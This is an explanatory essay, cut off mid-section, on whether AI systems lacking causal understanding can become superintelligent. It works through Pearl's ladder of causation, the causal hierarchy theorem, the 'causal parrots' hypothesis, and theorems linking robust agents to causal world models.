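# Can AI without causal understanding reach superintelligence, and what would count as evidence of progress?

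## The question and the terms it turns on

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, such as whether a drug cured a patient or whether a price rise will drive customers away. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether machines that learn from data can do this, and whether they need to. Some think that without understanding cause and effect, no machine can reach human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence, which means intelligence far above that of the best humans in nearly every field. Others think that today's systems already understand cause and effect, or can do without it.

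The modern debate began in 2018 with Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pearl had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. By 2018 he thought the field had got stuck at that kind of reasoning. In January, Pearl (2018) concluded in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", meaning systems that find patterns in data without any description of what produces the data. In a May interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he called deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, "curve fitting", and the phrase caught on. Curve fitting means adjusting a formula until it matches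 the recorded points. He added that he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems. The same year, he and the writer Dana Mackenzie published *The Book of Why*, which brought the argument to general readers.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already made this complaint in 2012, when he said that deep learning lacks ways of representing causal relationships, a remark he quotes in *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*. Pearl also claimed proof. He told Quanta Magazine that associations are not enough, and that this is a mathematical fact, not an opinion.

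### The argument and the replies to it

Applied to superintelligence, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence requires causal understanding.
2. Systems trained as today's are cannot acquire causal understanding.
3. So systems trained as today's are cannot become superintelligent.

Both premises appear in Pearl's work, though he wrote about human-level intelligence, not superintelligence. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) calls an understanding of cause and effect "a necessary (though not sufficient) ingredient" of human-level intelligence, and argues that systems which learn only associations cannot reason about new actions, experiments or causal explanations. Pearl's former student Elias Bareinboim said in MIT Technology Review's *What AI still can't do* (2020) that AI systems "are clueless" about causation.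 The magazine reported a growing consensus that progress would stall unless this changed.

Some critics deny the first premise. They argue that a system that predicts well enough, in enough fields, could outdo people without understanding causes at all. Pearl gave them some support by conceding that the limits he described do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, which make up a good deal of paid intellectual work. But a lot of that work is deciding what to do, which his concession does not cover.

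More of the replies deny the second premise, usually as it applies to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that first learn to predict text. People write down what they found out by acting, so a model trained on their writing may learn causes second-hand. A commenter in the forum discussion *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* goes further, arguing that humans learn causes because their knowledge is tied to their decisions, and that ChatGPT acquires both the knowledge and the decision-making by imitation. Pearl himself told Amstat News (2023) that one can learn a lot of causal information from books. Other critics point out that models no longer learn from text alone.

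Some researchers accept the conclusion and take it as a reason to build something else. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from July 2026, describes two camps. Some blame the structure of LLMs, which they think can never represent the world as humans do, and others blame the training. The difference matters for the second premise because, if the training is at fault, the same networks might succeed if trained differently. According to the article, though, there is little hard evidence that making models bigger will stop working any time soon.

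### The ladder of causation

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. At the first level, association, we ask what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Pearl writes this as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that we observe X. At the second level, intervention, we ask what will happen if we act, for example by banning cigarettes. He writes this as P(Y | do(X)), where do(X) means that someone sets X from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. At the third level, counterfactuals, we ask how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not shot him. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels.

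A made-up example shows why. A hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severe cases and half mild. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among severe cases, 60% recover with treatment and 50% without it. Among mild cases, 90% recover with treatment and 80% without it.

| | Treated | of whom recover | Untreated | of whom recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (500) | 400 | 240 (0.60) | 100 | 50 (0.50) |
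| Mild (500) | 100 | 90 (0.90) | 400 | 320 (0.80) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 330 (0.66) | 500 | 370 (0.74) |

The bottom row shows association. Treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, 0.66 against 0.74, so someone who only wants to predict recoveries should lower their estimate on learning that a patient was treated. But stopping treatment for that reason would be a bad mistake, because treatment raises recovery by ten points in each of the two rows above. The overall rate is lower for treated patients because doctors gave the treatment mostly to sicker patients, who were less likely to recover anyway. Statisticians call severity a confounder here because it affects both who gets treated and who recovers.

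To find the effect of treating everyone, Pearl uses the adjustment formula. With X for treatment, Y for recovery and Z for severity, it runs:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z.

In words: take the recovery rate within each severity group, weight it by that group's share of all patients, and add up.

Treat everyone: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.75

Treat no one: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.65

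In this example, seeing and doing differ only in how the recovery rates are weighted. The raw figure of 0.66 weights the same rates by the shares of severe and mild cases among the treated (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2).

The table alone can't justify the reweighting. The formula is correct if severity comes before treatment and is the only thing that influences both treatment and recovery. Suppose instead that "severe" records a complication that the treatment can cause, and that occurs in 80% of treated patients and 20% of the rest. Every number in the table stays the same, but the complication is now part of the treatment's effect, so adjusting for it would hide the harm. If nothing else confounds the comparison, the true effect is 0.66 against 0.74, and the hospital should stop treating. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which variables influence which. A causal model is a description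 of those influences from which one can compute the effects of interventions. Pearl notes that in his own three-variable example, too, the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumed arrows.

The error can also go in the other direction. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented drug that looks excellent because 74% of people who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If everyone took it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. In the model, physicians mostly prescribe the drug to people with natural resistance to the disease, and it helps those people but harms everyone else.

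Suppose the hospital's doctors did not treat a woman with a severe case, and she did not recover. Would she have recovered with treatment? Her chance may differ from 0.6, the recovery rate for treated severe cases, because we also know that she did not recover without treatment. If severity is again the only confounder, then out of 100 severe patients, 50 would recover untreated and 60 would recover treated. If the treatment never hurts anyone, those 60 are the 50 who would recover anyway and 10 of the other 50, so her chance was 10 in 50, or 0.2. But the treatment might instead rescue all 50 who would not recover on their own and prevent 40 of the others from recovering. Sixty would still recover with treatment, but her chance would have been 1. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish these two cases, because no one can both treat and not treat the same patient.

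A sufficiently detailed causal model does give an answer, and *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) describes the computation in three steps. The first, abduction, uses what happened to the patient to update the probabilities of the hidden factors in her case. The second, action, sets the treatment to the option she did not get. The third, prediction, runs the model forward with the updated factors. Bareinboim and colleagues specify every mechanism behind their drug, so they can do this for the patients who went without it and died. They find that only about 2% of these patients would have lived had they taken it.

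### Three senses of causal understanding

The phrase "causal understanding" appears in both premises, and people use it for at least three abilities. Pearl touched on all three in an interview with Quanta Magazine, where he said he wanted machines that can talk with people about cause and effect, machines with a model of their environment, and a "robot scientist" that plans experiments.

The first sense of causal understanding is answering causal questions correctly. Someone who has read in a medical journal that the hospital should treat everyone can give the right advice without knowing why it is right. Written tests measure this ability, but it takes some care to design them so that test-takers can't pass by recalling answers instead of working them out.

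The second is having an internal causal model, meaning that the system represents what influences what and uses that representation to reach its answers. Such a model is useful when circumstances change. If severe cases rise from half of the patients to 80%, a doctor who has the diagram and the formula can work out that treating everyone will now yield 0.66 and treating no one 0.56, although neither number is in the remembered journal article. Correct answers in changed circumstances are therefore some evidence of a causal model, and researchers can also look for one inside the network.

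The third is discovering new causes by experiment. If nobody at the hospital had thought to record severity, the adjustment formula would be useless, but a doctor who assigned treatment by coin flip would still find recovery rates of about 0.75 and 0.65, because the flip doesn't depend on severity. Running that experiment takes very little theory. It is much harder to decide which of a thousand possible experiments to run, and what to try next when the result makes no sense.

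A system can have some of these abilities without others, so the argument works only if both premises use the phrase in the same sense. The first premise is most plausible for discovery, since it is hard to see how a system could far surpass the best human scientists without finding causes that no human knows. Pearl's mathematics directly supports the second premise only for a system that has passively recorded data and no causal assumptions to add to it. Showing that such a system cannot discover causes does not show that an LLM lacks an internal causal model, let alone that it will answer causal questions wrongly.

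### How current models are made

Developers now build a leading model in stages. First they train a neural network to predict text, adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. This stage best fits Pearl's description. He anticipated the reply that deep learning does something cleverer than fitting curves. He answered that a system that optimises some property of the observed data, "however noble or sophisticated", stays on the first level so long as it makes no reference to the world outside the data. In 2018 he was not discussing data that consist largely of people explaining causes to one another.

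Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a piece of software, and a checking program, a person or another model scores the attempt. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use this method to produce reasoning models, which are LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In reinforcement learning, the learner sees the consequences of its own choices. Bareinboim and colleagues put it on the second level of the causal ladder, above the ordinary learning of patterns on the first. The corresponding table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) lists multi-armed bandits on the second level. These are a simple case in which a learner repeatedly picks among a few options and sees the reward from each pick.

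A system can be on the second level without a general grasp of causes. By 2020, programs had mastered chess and Go through trial and error, but MIT Technology Review objected that year that the method fails in messier real-world settings and leaves a machine with no general idea of how to play other games. LLMs also use trial and error, but they start with broad knowledge from text, which the game-playing programs lacked. Placing LLMs on the second level does not show how far their practice on code and mathematics carries over to medicine or economics.

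Lastly, developers give the model tools. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the searches or programs that the model writes and returns the results as text. A model that runs a program, reads the error message, changes one line and runs it again has carried out a small intervention. When a system does this over many steps to pursue a goal, researchers call it an agent. The second premise is about systems "trained as today's are", and for the leading models that description now has to include all of this.

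### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means the ability to do, at human level, most of the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence goes far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Both definitions are disputed. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) quotes a *Nature* commentary that defines general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities and holds that LLMs already have it. He rejects the claim as circular because engineers design LLMs to produce the behaviour that this standard counts as intelligence. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil describes superintelligence as flawless abstraction and prediction wherever prediction is possible, and notes that some people count AGI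 as a form of superintelligence. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* reports that US President Donald Trump has declared that "super intelligence" is already here, but finds no basis for the claim.

The first premise is more plausible under some definitions than others. If the *Nature* authors are right that LLMs already qualify as generally intelligent, then either these models understand causes or general intelligence does not require causal understanding. Either possibility would undermine Pearl's claim about the human level. Zenil's emphasis on prediction makes it easier for a system to qualify without ever working out what would happen if it acted. A system far better than the best humans in nearly every field would also have to surpass them in experimental science, where the premise is hard to deny.

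## What observation alone cannot reveal, and whether this limits language models

When Pearl calls his claim a mathematical fact, the mathematics concerns what one can learn by watching. Two imaginary machines show the problem. Each has two displays, X and Y, and every minute each display shows a 0 or a 1. In machine A, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X nine times out of ten and shows the opposite value the tenth time. In machine B, the coin sets Y, and X copies Y nine times out of ten. Someone who watches either machine will find the same probabilities:

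| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

In both machines, Y is 1 in 90% of the cases where X is 1 (0.45 out of 0.50). Now suppose someone opens each machine and fixes X at 1. In machine A, Y still copies X, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.9. In machine B, Y still follows the coin, so the probability is 0.5.

Watching for longer won't help, because the table already gives the exact probabilities that an endless record would produce. A third candidate, machine C, has a hidden wheel that picks a pair of values with the probabilities in the table and sends one value to each display. Neither display affects the other, so fixing one has no effect on the other.

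The record slightly narrows down the probability that Y would show 1 if X were fixed at 1. X shows 1 by itself half the time, and fixing it at 1 makes no difference on those occasions, which contribute 0.45 to the probability. On the other occasions, Y might show 1 always, sometimes or never, so the probability is between 0.45 and 0.95. The watcher therefore can't tell whether fixing X at 1 would make Y more likely than usual to show 1.

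### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues, who made up the example of the drug with the misleading survival rates, proved in the same work that the machines are not a special case. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, the levels of Pearl's ladder almost never "collapse". For a given causal model, the second level collapses into the first if every other model that produces the same observations also gives the same answers to all questions about interventions. The third level collapses into the second if every other model that gives the same results for all possible experiments also gives the same answers to all counterfactual questions.

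"Almost never" here means that if we pick a causal model at random from any smooth distribution (one that doesn't concentrate probability on particular models), the probability that its levels collapse is zero. A random point on a ruler likewise has zero probability of landing exactly on the 10 cm mark. Such models do exist, however. If Y always copies X, for example, experiments settle every counterfactual about the pair.

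All of the exceptions lie between the second level and the third. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) shows that the second level never collapses into the first unless one adds assumptions. The proof uses the same trick as machine C. If some variables in a model depend on others, one can always build a rival model that fits the same observations, in which a single hidden factor sets all the variables and none affects any other.

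If no variable depends on any other, the rival model must instead contain an effect that doesn't show up in the observations. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which half of a population takes a treatment, half recovers, and recovery is equally common with and without the treatment. These figures fit the obvious model, in which the treatment does nothing, but they also fit a second model, in which treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%. In the second model, a quarter of the population would recover only if treated but never takes the treatment.

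The theorem guarantees only that some causal questions will remain open, not that all of them will, and the researchers who proved it warn against reading it as a general impossibility result. Much of their field consists of working out when observations plus modest assumptions are enough. They do conclude that answering a question at one level requires knowledge from that level or a higher one, and that no amount of data or computing power can replace it. That knowledge can come from an experiment, an assumption, or someone who already has it. The proof does not involve neural networks, and the same limit applies to an epidemiologist who has only patient records as to any machine.

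### How Pearl's argument changed

The theorem applies to language models only if their training data are observations. In one sense they are, since the network reads about smoking without making anybody smoke. A causality researcher on Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers* recalls reasoning this way. He knew that causality requires interventional data, so he expected to beat ChatGPT easily. He asked it whether smoking causes lung cancer and whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it got both right.

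Pearl had a similar experience. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, a September 2023 interview for the magazine of the American Statistical Association, his co-author Mackenzie (2023) asked for his first reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl replied that he had had to reconsider his proof, because he had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information.

Pearl tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from *The Book of Why*. A captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire? ChatGPT first remarked on the danger of shooting people. After more prompting, it answered that the second rifleman's shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, and it correctly called this overdetermination, where an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Pearl gave the answer an A+. The question is counterfactual,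 which places it at the top level of his ladder of causation.

Pearl told Mackenzie that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because text may contain information from the second and third levels. In a later podcast interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, he said that LLMs do not violate the restrictions, because they take in human knowledge that already comes from higher levels. He said they work from world models written by people and summarise them. The later wording is better, because the theorem still holds. Pearl's mistake in 2018 was to treat all training data as first-level data.

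He kept the rest of his case. He told Mackenzie that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, no structure in which to embed new knowledge. His evidence was that you have to start prompting from scratch when you ask about a problem with the same causal structure as the firing squad, such as one about inoculations. This is thin evidence for such a large claim, because it concerns one product in 2023, and because a person who needs a second explanation to see that two puzzles are alike may still have understood the first.

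He also thinks that today's LLMs cannot act as automated scientists without access to articles on the Internet, a claim that is easier to test. In the Peterman Post interview, he proposed testing a system by giving it raw data on patients, smoking and cancer and letting it run some experiments. But he sees no impediment to reaching AGI by combining the abilities of LLMs with a calculus of interventions and counterfactuals. An LLM that writes and runs a program for the adjustment formula is arguably already a crude version of that combination.

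### Correlations between causal facts

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) explains how a system that learns only correlations could give correct causal answers. The paper notes that the theorem seems to rule out causal inference by language models of any size. But the causal assumptions that the theorem requires may appear in the training data, which the paper calls a loophole.

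Suppose many people have experimented on machine A and reported their results in sentences such as "we set X to 1, and Y showed 1". A network trained to predict this text will learn how often "Y showed 1" follows "we set X to 1". That frequency is a correlation in the text, a first-level quantity. But if the reports are honest and complete, it is 0.9, which is exactly P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) for the machine, so the network has learned the right answer without ever touching the machine.

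Zečević and colleagues describe two ways a learner could find out that altitude affects temperature. It could collect measurements from cities and mountain ranges and fit a causal model, or it could read Wikipedia. They describe the second route with what they call a meta causal model, whose variables are causal facts about other models rather than quantities like altitude. They conjecture that whenever an LLM answers a causal question correctly, its training text exposed a correlation between such facts. If so, the LLM is a "causal parrot" that repeats what people have found out. Their tests of the models of the time suggested to them that LLMs were weak even as causal parrots.

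This would also explain some of the errors. Even if encyclopedia articles are correct, other text on the Internet may not be. Honest reports can also mislead readers when some results are left out. Suppose that experimenters on machine B publish every trial in which Y shows 1 but only half of the others. Setting X does nothing in machine B, so Y shows 1 in half of all trials, but it will show 1 in two thirds of the published ones. A person or language model relying on those reports would wrongly conclude that setting X makes Y more likely to show 1.

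Whether parroting counts as causal understanding depends on the definition. Zečević and colleagues write that a model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about interventions, wherever that fact came from. By that standard, an LLM that knows how altitude affects temperature is causal with respect to that question, which seems to conflict with their claim that LLMs "cannot be causal". They reconcile the two by saying that learning from physical measurements is arguably what we mean by understanding, and that reading an article is not. That distinction would also exclude what most people know about altitude and temperature, since they have never measured the relationship themselves.

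Pearl argued in the Peterman Post interview that the number of causal questions about a system grows so fast with the number of variables that nobody could store all the answers. A system with 20 on-off variables, each of which we can leave alone, switch on or switch off, already allows about 3.5 billion interventions. For a long time he took this to mean that a machine that could fake causal reasoning would have to possess it. He now says that LLMs get around the problem by taking the answers from other people. That works for questions people have already answered. If an LLM reliably answered questions about systems that someone had just made up, it would have to be working the answers out, which would be evidence against the parrot hypothesis.

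Because text reports experiments, the theorem does little to limit what a language model can learn about causes that people have written about. A model can also combine findings from different texts. If one paper reports that A causes B and another that B causes C, the model can connect the two even if no author has. But reading alone will not reveal a cause if no text contains useful information about it, directly or in pieces.

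### Learning to experiment by imitation

A student can learn from a textbook how to run an experiment, and then run one that isn't in the book. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a neural network can do the same. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained an agent only by imitation, without letting it act until training was over.

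Suppose an expert always starts by changing each variable in turn and observing what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first step is a fixed routine, which an imitator can copy without knowing anything about the system in front of it. Running the routine on a new system gives the imitator all the information it needs. Success then depends on whether it has learned to use such results in general, which the hierarchy theorem does not rule out.

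The experiment used systems of five variables, A to E. The researchers drew new causal links, strengths and noise levels for every episode. In each episode, an expert spent five steps changing the variables one by one, was then told which variable to maximize, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned to predict the expert's actions. In all the training episodes, D had no influence on E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two correlate. In the test, the agent had to raise E in systems where E depended mostly on D.

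The agent earned close to the maximum reward, both when D itself was the best variable to change and when D was a link between the best variable and E. An agent that had only absorbed typical facts from its training data would have learned to leave D alone. The agent's choices also matched the expert's significantly better than did those of each of four simpler strategies. One repeated whichever action had been followed by the highest value of the goal variable, another picked the variable whose change had moved the goal most, and two relied on correlations. As the theorem would suggest, follow-up tests showed that the agent had to intervene during the test, not just observe.

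A second version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode, and the agent received a cue showing which five. It learned to experiment once on each relevant variable and ignore the rest, even for combinations of variables it had not seen in training. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Given a prompt with a few examples of experiments, along with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases.

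These results are consistent with the theorem, because the agent learned a method passively and then discovered the causes in each new system by acting. But they undermine the premise that systems trained like today's cannot acquire causal understanding, at least if understanding means being able to discover causes by experiment. Passive training can teach that ability, provided the system can act later.

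It's unclear how far the result generalizes, because the agent knew from the start what the variables were and could set any of them at will. It also had unlimited demonstrations from an expert who made no mistakes. Scientists looking for the cause of an unexplained disease don't start with a list of five candidates that they can change at will, and coming up with the list may be most of the work.

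### Learning from one's own actions

Reinforcement learning removes the restriction to passive data, because the system also acts during training. Mackenzie asked Pearl whether this gets a machine to the second level of the ladder. Pearl said yes, then put it at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move gives better chances of checkmate than another. But in his view it can't infer anything about a third move it has never tried, or work out what would happen if it combined two actions it has only tried separately.

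A staircase light with two switches illustrates the second limitation. Starting with the light off, flipping either switch alone turns it on. Flipping both leaves it off with ordinary staircase wiring, but turns it on if the wiring needs only one of the switches to be on. Flipping one switch at a time gives the same results with either wiring, so the learner has to try the combination or know something about the wiring.

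Pearl's first limitation is overstated if he means it to apply to all reinforcement learning. A program that stored a separate score for every move would have no information about an untried one. But programs built on neural networks can estimate the value of new positions from similar ones, and they could not play chess well otherwise. These estimates can be wrong, and a resemblance that held in training may not hold for a new kind of move.

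However, much reinforcement learning uses data from someone else's actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes online learning, in which an agent acts and observes the outcome, from off-policy learning, in which it learns from data generated by a different agent or policy. Off-policy learning can reintroduce confounding. If a system learned from the hospital's treatment records and nobody had recorded severity, it would estimate that treatment does harm, even though every record describes something a doctor actually did. In online learning, the system chooses its own actions, so no factor hidden from it influences those choices.

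In the same introduction, the three researchers reject the idea that the standard ways of learning would eventually reveal every causal relation. They say these methods miss problems such as deciding whether and where to intervene. But they don't regard the weaknesses of current systems as a fundamental barrier.

Language models act mostly on computers, and changing a line of code can't show a model what a new drug does to the liver. Someone has to run a trial to find that out, whether a model or a person proposed it. So this reply to Pearl makes learning such effects possible, but it can be expensive for drugs or economic policy. When the Peterman Post interviewer suggested having a fleet of robots experiment at random and feed the results back into an LLM, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what is missing. He added that he would still want to know how humans do it, since monkeys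 never came up with Maxwell's equations.

### Assumptions, and causes that no one has described

When there is no report to read and no experiment to run, causal conclusions depend on assumptions. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) treat it as basic to their subject that conclusions about interventions require assumptions beyond those needed to study associations. With the right assumptions, observations can reveal the direction of causation.

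Suppose someone rolls a die to get X, then tosses a coin and adds 1 for heads to get Y. An observer who sees only the pairs of numbers can work out which one causes the other by assuming that the effect equals the cause plus some independent noise. The assumption holds if X is the cause, because whatever the die shows, Y is equally likely to be the same number or one higher. If Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4, but if Y is 1 or 7, X has only one possible value, so the noise would have to depend on Y if Y were the cause, which means X must be the cause. Ibeling and Icard cite a general result of this kind, that observations alone are enough to recover the whole causal model if the relations are linear, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes.

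Another common assumption is faithfulness, which says roughly that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. It would exclude the treatment that helps only the people who never take it. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, researchers can often recover parts of a causal diagram from observations under assumptions like this one. But these assumptions would not help with the two machines. Their table is symmetrical, so any rule that infers the direction from the numbers would have to give the same answer with X and Y swapped.

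We can't verify the assumptions from the data. A hidden wheel like the one in machine C could have produced any table of observations, so no table can rule one out. Ibeling and Icard prove a similar result for counterfactuals. If an assumption is strong enough to let us infer arbitrary counterfactuals from observations and experiments, no statistical test can verify it, even with unlimited data from every possible experiment.

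This limit applies to people as much as to machines, yet people discover causes all the time, so they must get their assumptions from somewhere. Pearl told Mackenzie that humans are born with a causal model, or a template for one, which they update as they learn. In the Peterman Post interview, he described a baby who, without Internet access, plays with toys until it works out which ones make a noise. But the baby is also experimenting, so this is not an example of learning by observation alone. If evolution can supply a template, there is no obvious reason why training couldn't, and the hierarchy theorem doesn't rule it out.

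LLMs get causal assumptions from text, and these can apply to data that nobody has analysed. Suppose a hospital gives a model new records with a column headed "severity on admission". The model can infer from the heading that severity came before treatment, and use the adjustment formula to estimate a treatment effect that appears nowhere in its training text. If severity is the only confounder, the estimate will be right. A model trained on text could therefore find a cause that no one has described, much as an epidemiologist would. Pearl's proposed test would rule this out because it bars the system from using articles, but an epidemiologist also relies on knowledge from reading to analyse such records.

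The hard cases are those where the literature suggests the wrong assumptions, or none. If the confounder were a habit that nobody had recorded, no one could identify it from the column headings or the numbers. Someone would have to suspect it and check, or run a randomised trial.

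## Why an agent that copes with change must have learned causes

The limits of observation show that a learner can fail to discover causes, but not that this failure would matter. Some critics of the premise that superintelligence requires causal understanding argue that a system that predicts well from correlations might never need to know what causes what. The best reply is that correlations can change. At the hospital, 66% of treated patients recover, and a system that has memorised this figure will predict well while the doctors keep choosing patients in the same way. If they start treating everyone, the figure rises to 75%, and the system's predictions will be wrong unless it knows why fewer treated patients recovered before.

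A distribution shift is a change between the conditions an agent is trained in and those it is used in. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that chooses well under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure how well an agent chooses by its regret, which is how much worse it does on average than it would with the best possible choices.

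### Reading causes off an agent's bets

The two machines produce identical records, although X drives Y in machine A and Y drives X in machine B. An agent can either bet on Y, which pays 1 if Y shows 1 and nothing otherwise, or decline and receive 0.7. The agent can't see the displays, but we tell it what we have done to the machine.

If we fix X at 1, the bet is worth 0.9 on machine A and 0.5 on machine B, so a good agent bets on A and declines on B. An agent that knew only the record would have to treat both machines alike, so it would choose badly on one of them.

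From a single choice we learn only whether the agent's odds lie above or below 0.7. To find the exact odds, we make the bet on machine A worse. We announce that we will fix X at 1 with probability q and otherwise fix Y at 0, in which case the bet is sure to lose. Then we lower q until the agent stops betting. On machine B the agent declines from the start, so we instead make the bet better by fixing Y at 1 whenever we don't fix X.

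| | With probability q | Otherwise | Value of the bet | Choice flips at | Implied P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | do(X=1) | do(Y=0) | 0.9q | q = 0.778 | 0.7 / 0.778 = 0.9 |
| Machine B | do(X=1) | do(Y=1) | 0.5q + (1 − q) | q = 0.6 | 1 − 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 |

We worked out what fixing X does to Y from the payoffs and the agent's choices alone, without looking inside either machine. Repeating the exercise with X fixed at 0 gives 0.1 for machine A and 0.5 for machine B. So changing X affects Y in machine A but not in machine B, which means only machine A has a causal arrow from X to Y.

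Richens and Everitt prove the general case by repeating this trick. They start with the variables that directly affect the payoff and find how each responds when they hold all the others fixed. Then they do the same for the causes of those variables, and so on up the chain.

### What the theorems say

The shifts in question are what they call local interventions. These change a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it, adding 3 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. The set also includes every random mixture of such changes, like the ones in the table. There are three theorems:

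1. If an agent makes the best choice under every such shift, its choices determine which variables influence which, and how strongly, for all the variables that bear on its payoff.
2. If its regret never exceeds some small amount δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model, and the errors in that model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ.
3. Conversely, anyone who has the causal model can work out the best choice under any of these shifts, and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the regret grows in proportion to its error.

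The second theorem is the one that matters in practice, since no real agent is perfect. If the agent betting on machine A can have a regret of up to 0.02, it may stop betting anywhere between q = 0.756 and q = 0.8, and our estimate of the 0.9 could be anything from 0.875 to 0.926. If we allow 0.04, the range is 0.851 to 0.955, about twice as wide. At 0.2, the same choices would be acceptable on both machines, and we could no longer tell the machines apart. Because of such errors, the recovered model may leave out weak causal links, but the method never adds a link that isn't there. Richens and Everitt also tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden on-off variables, and showed that it can recover the model from simulated agents.

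All this holds for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is an environment where a variable makes the payoff more erratic without changing its average. An agent that maximises its average payoff can ignore that variable, so we can't learn anything about the variable from the agent's choices.

Their example of an agent facing change is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and moves to a new ward, where everyone has already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To keep making good assessments, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the disease and how the disease produces the symptoms. A medical AI that matched the doctor in every such ward would need the same knowledge.

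### What the conditions exclude

The theorems let us recover only the causes that affect the payoff. In machine B, X has no effect on Y, and the bet pays out on Y alone, so we cannot learn from the agent's choices how faithfully X copies Y. We can if the agent sees X before it bets. When X shows 1 without our intervention, the agent should bet on either machine, because Y then shows 1 nine times out of ten. When we have forced X to 1, it should still bet on machine A but not on machine B. To choose well in both situations, the agent has to know how X comes about, so we can infer this from its choices.

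The theorems also assume that the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment. This holds for betting on a machine or classifying an image, but not for a robot or a company, whose actions change their surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such cases, because they made the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

A bigger demand is that the agent cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. Nobody has shown that any person or machine does this in a setting as complicated as medicine. An agent that copes with fewer shifts, or copes less well, presumably has part of the causal model. On the other hand, the theorems assume the agent is told which shift has occurred, which makes its task easier. An agent that isn't told has to identify the shift as well, so it still needs everything the informed agent needs.

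Finally, the theorems describe what a robust agent has, but they do not guarantee that any training method will produce one. They do constrain the training data. The agent's policy (its rule for choosing) is derived from that data, so the causal model must be recoverable from the data too. Someone who has only the record of machine A or machine B, and no further assumptions, cannot build an agent that bets well after we fix X. Richens and Everitt describe adapting to new conditions as containing a hidden causal discovery problem. A little extra data can be enough to solve it. If we fix Y at 1 and show the learner only X, X will be 1 in 90% of cases on machine B and in half of them on machine A.

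This result, together with the hierarchy theorem, strengthens Pearl's case against systems that have only passive records and no causal assumptions, because such systems cannot be robust to interventions. The case does not cover language models, because their training text includes reports of experiments.

### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned to agents that do change their surroundings. They also required a different kind of flexibility, in which the agent has to handle new goals in the same environment.

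The environment has a finite number of states. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of reaching each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, it must reach a goal at least 72% of the time if a perfect agent would reach it 80% of the time.

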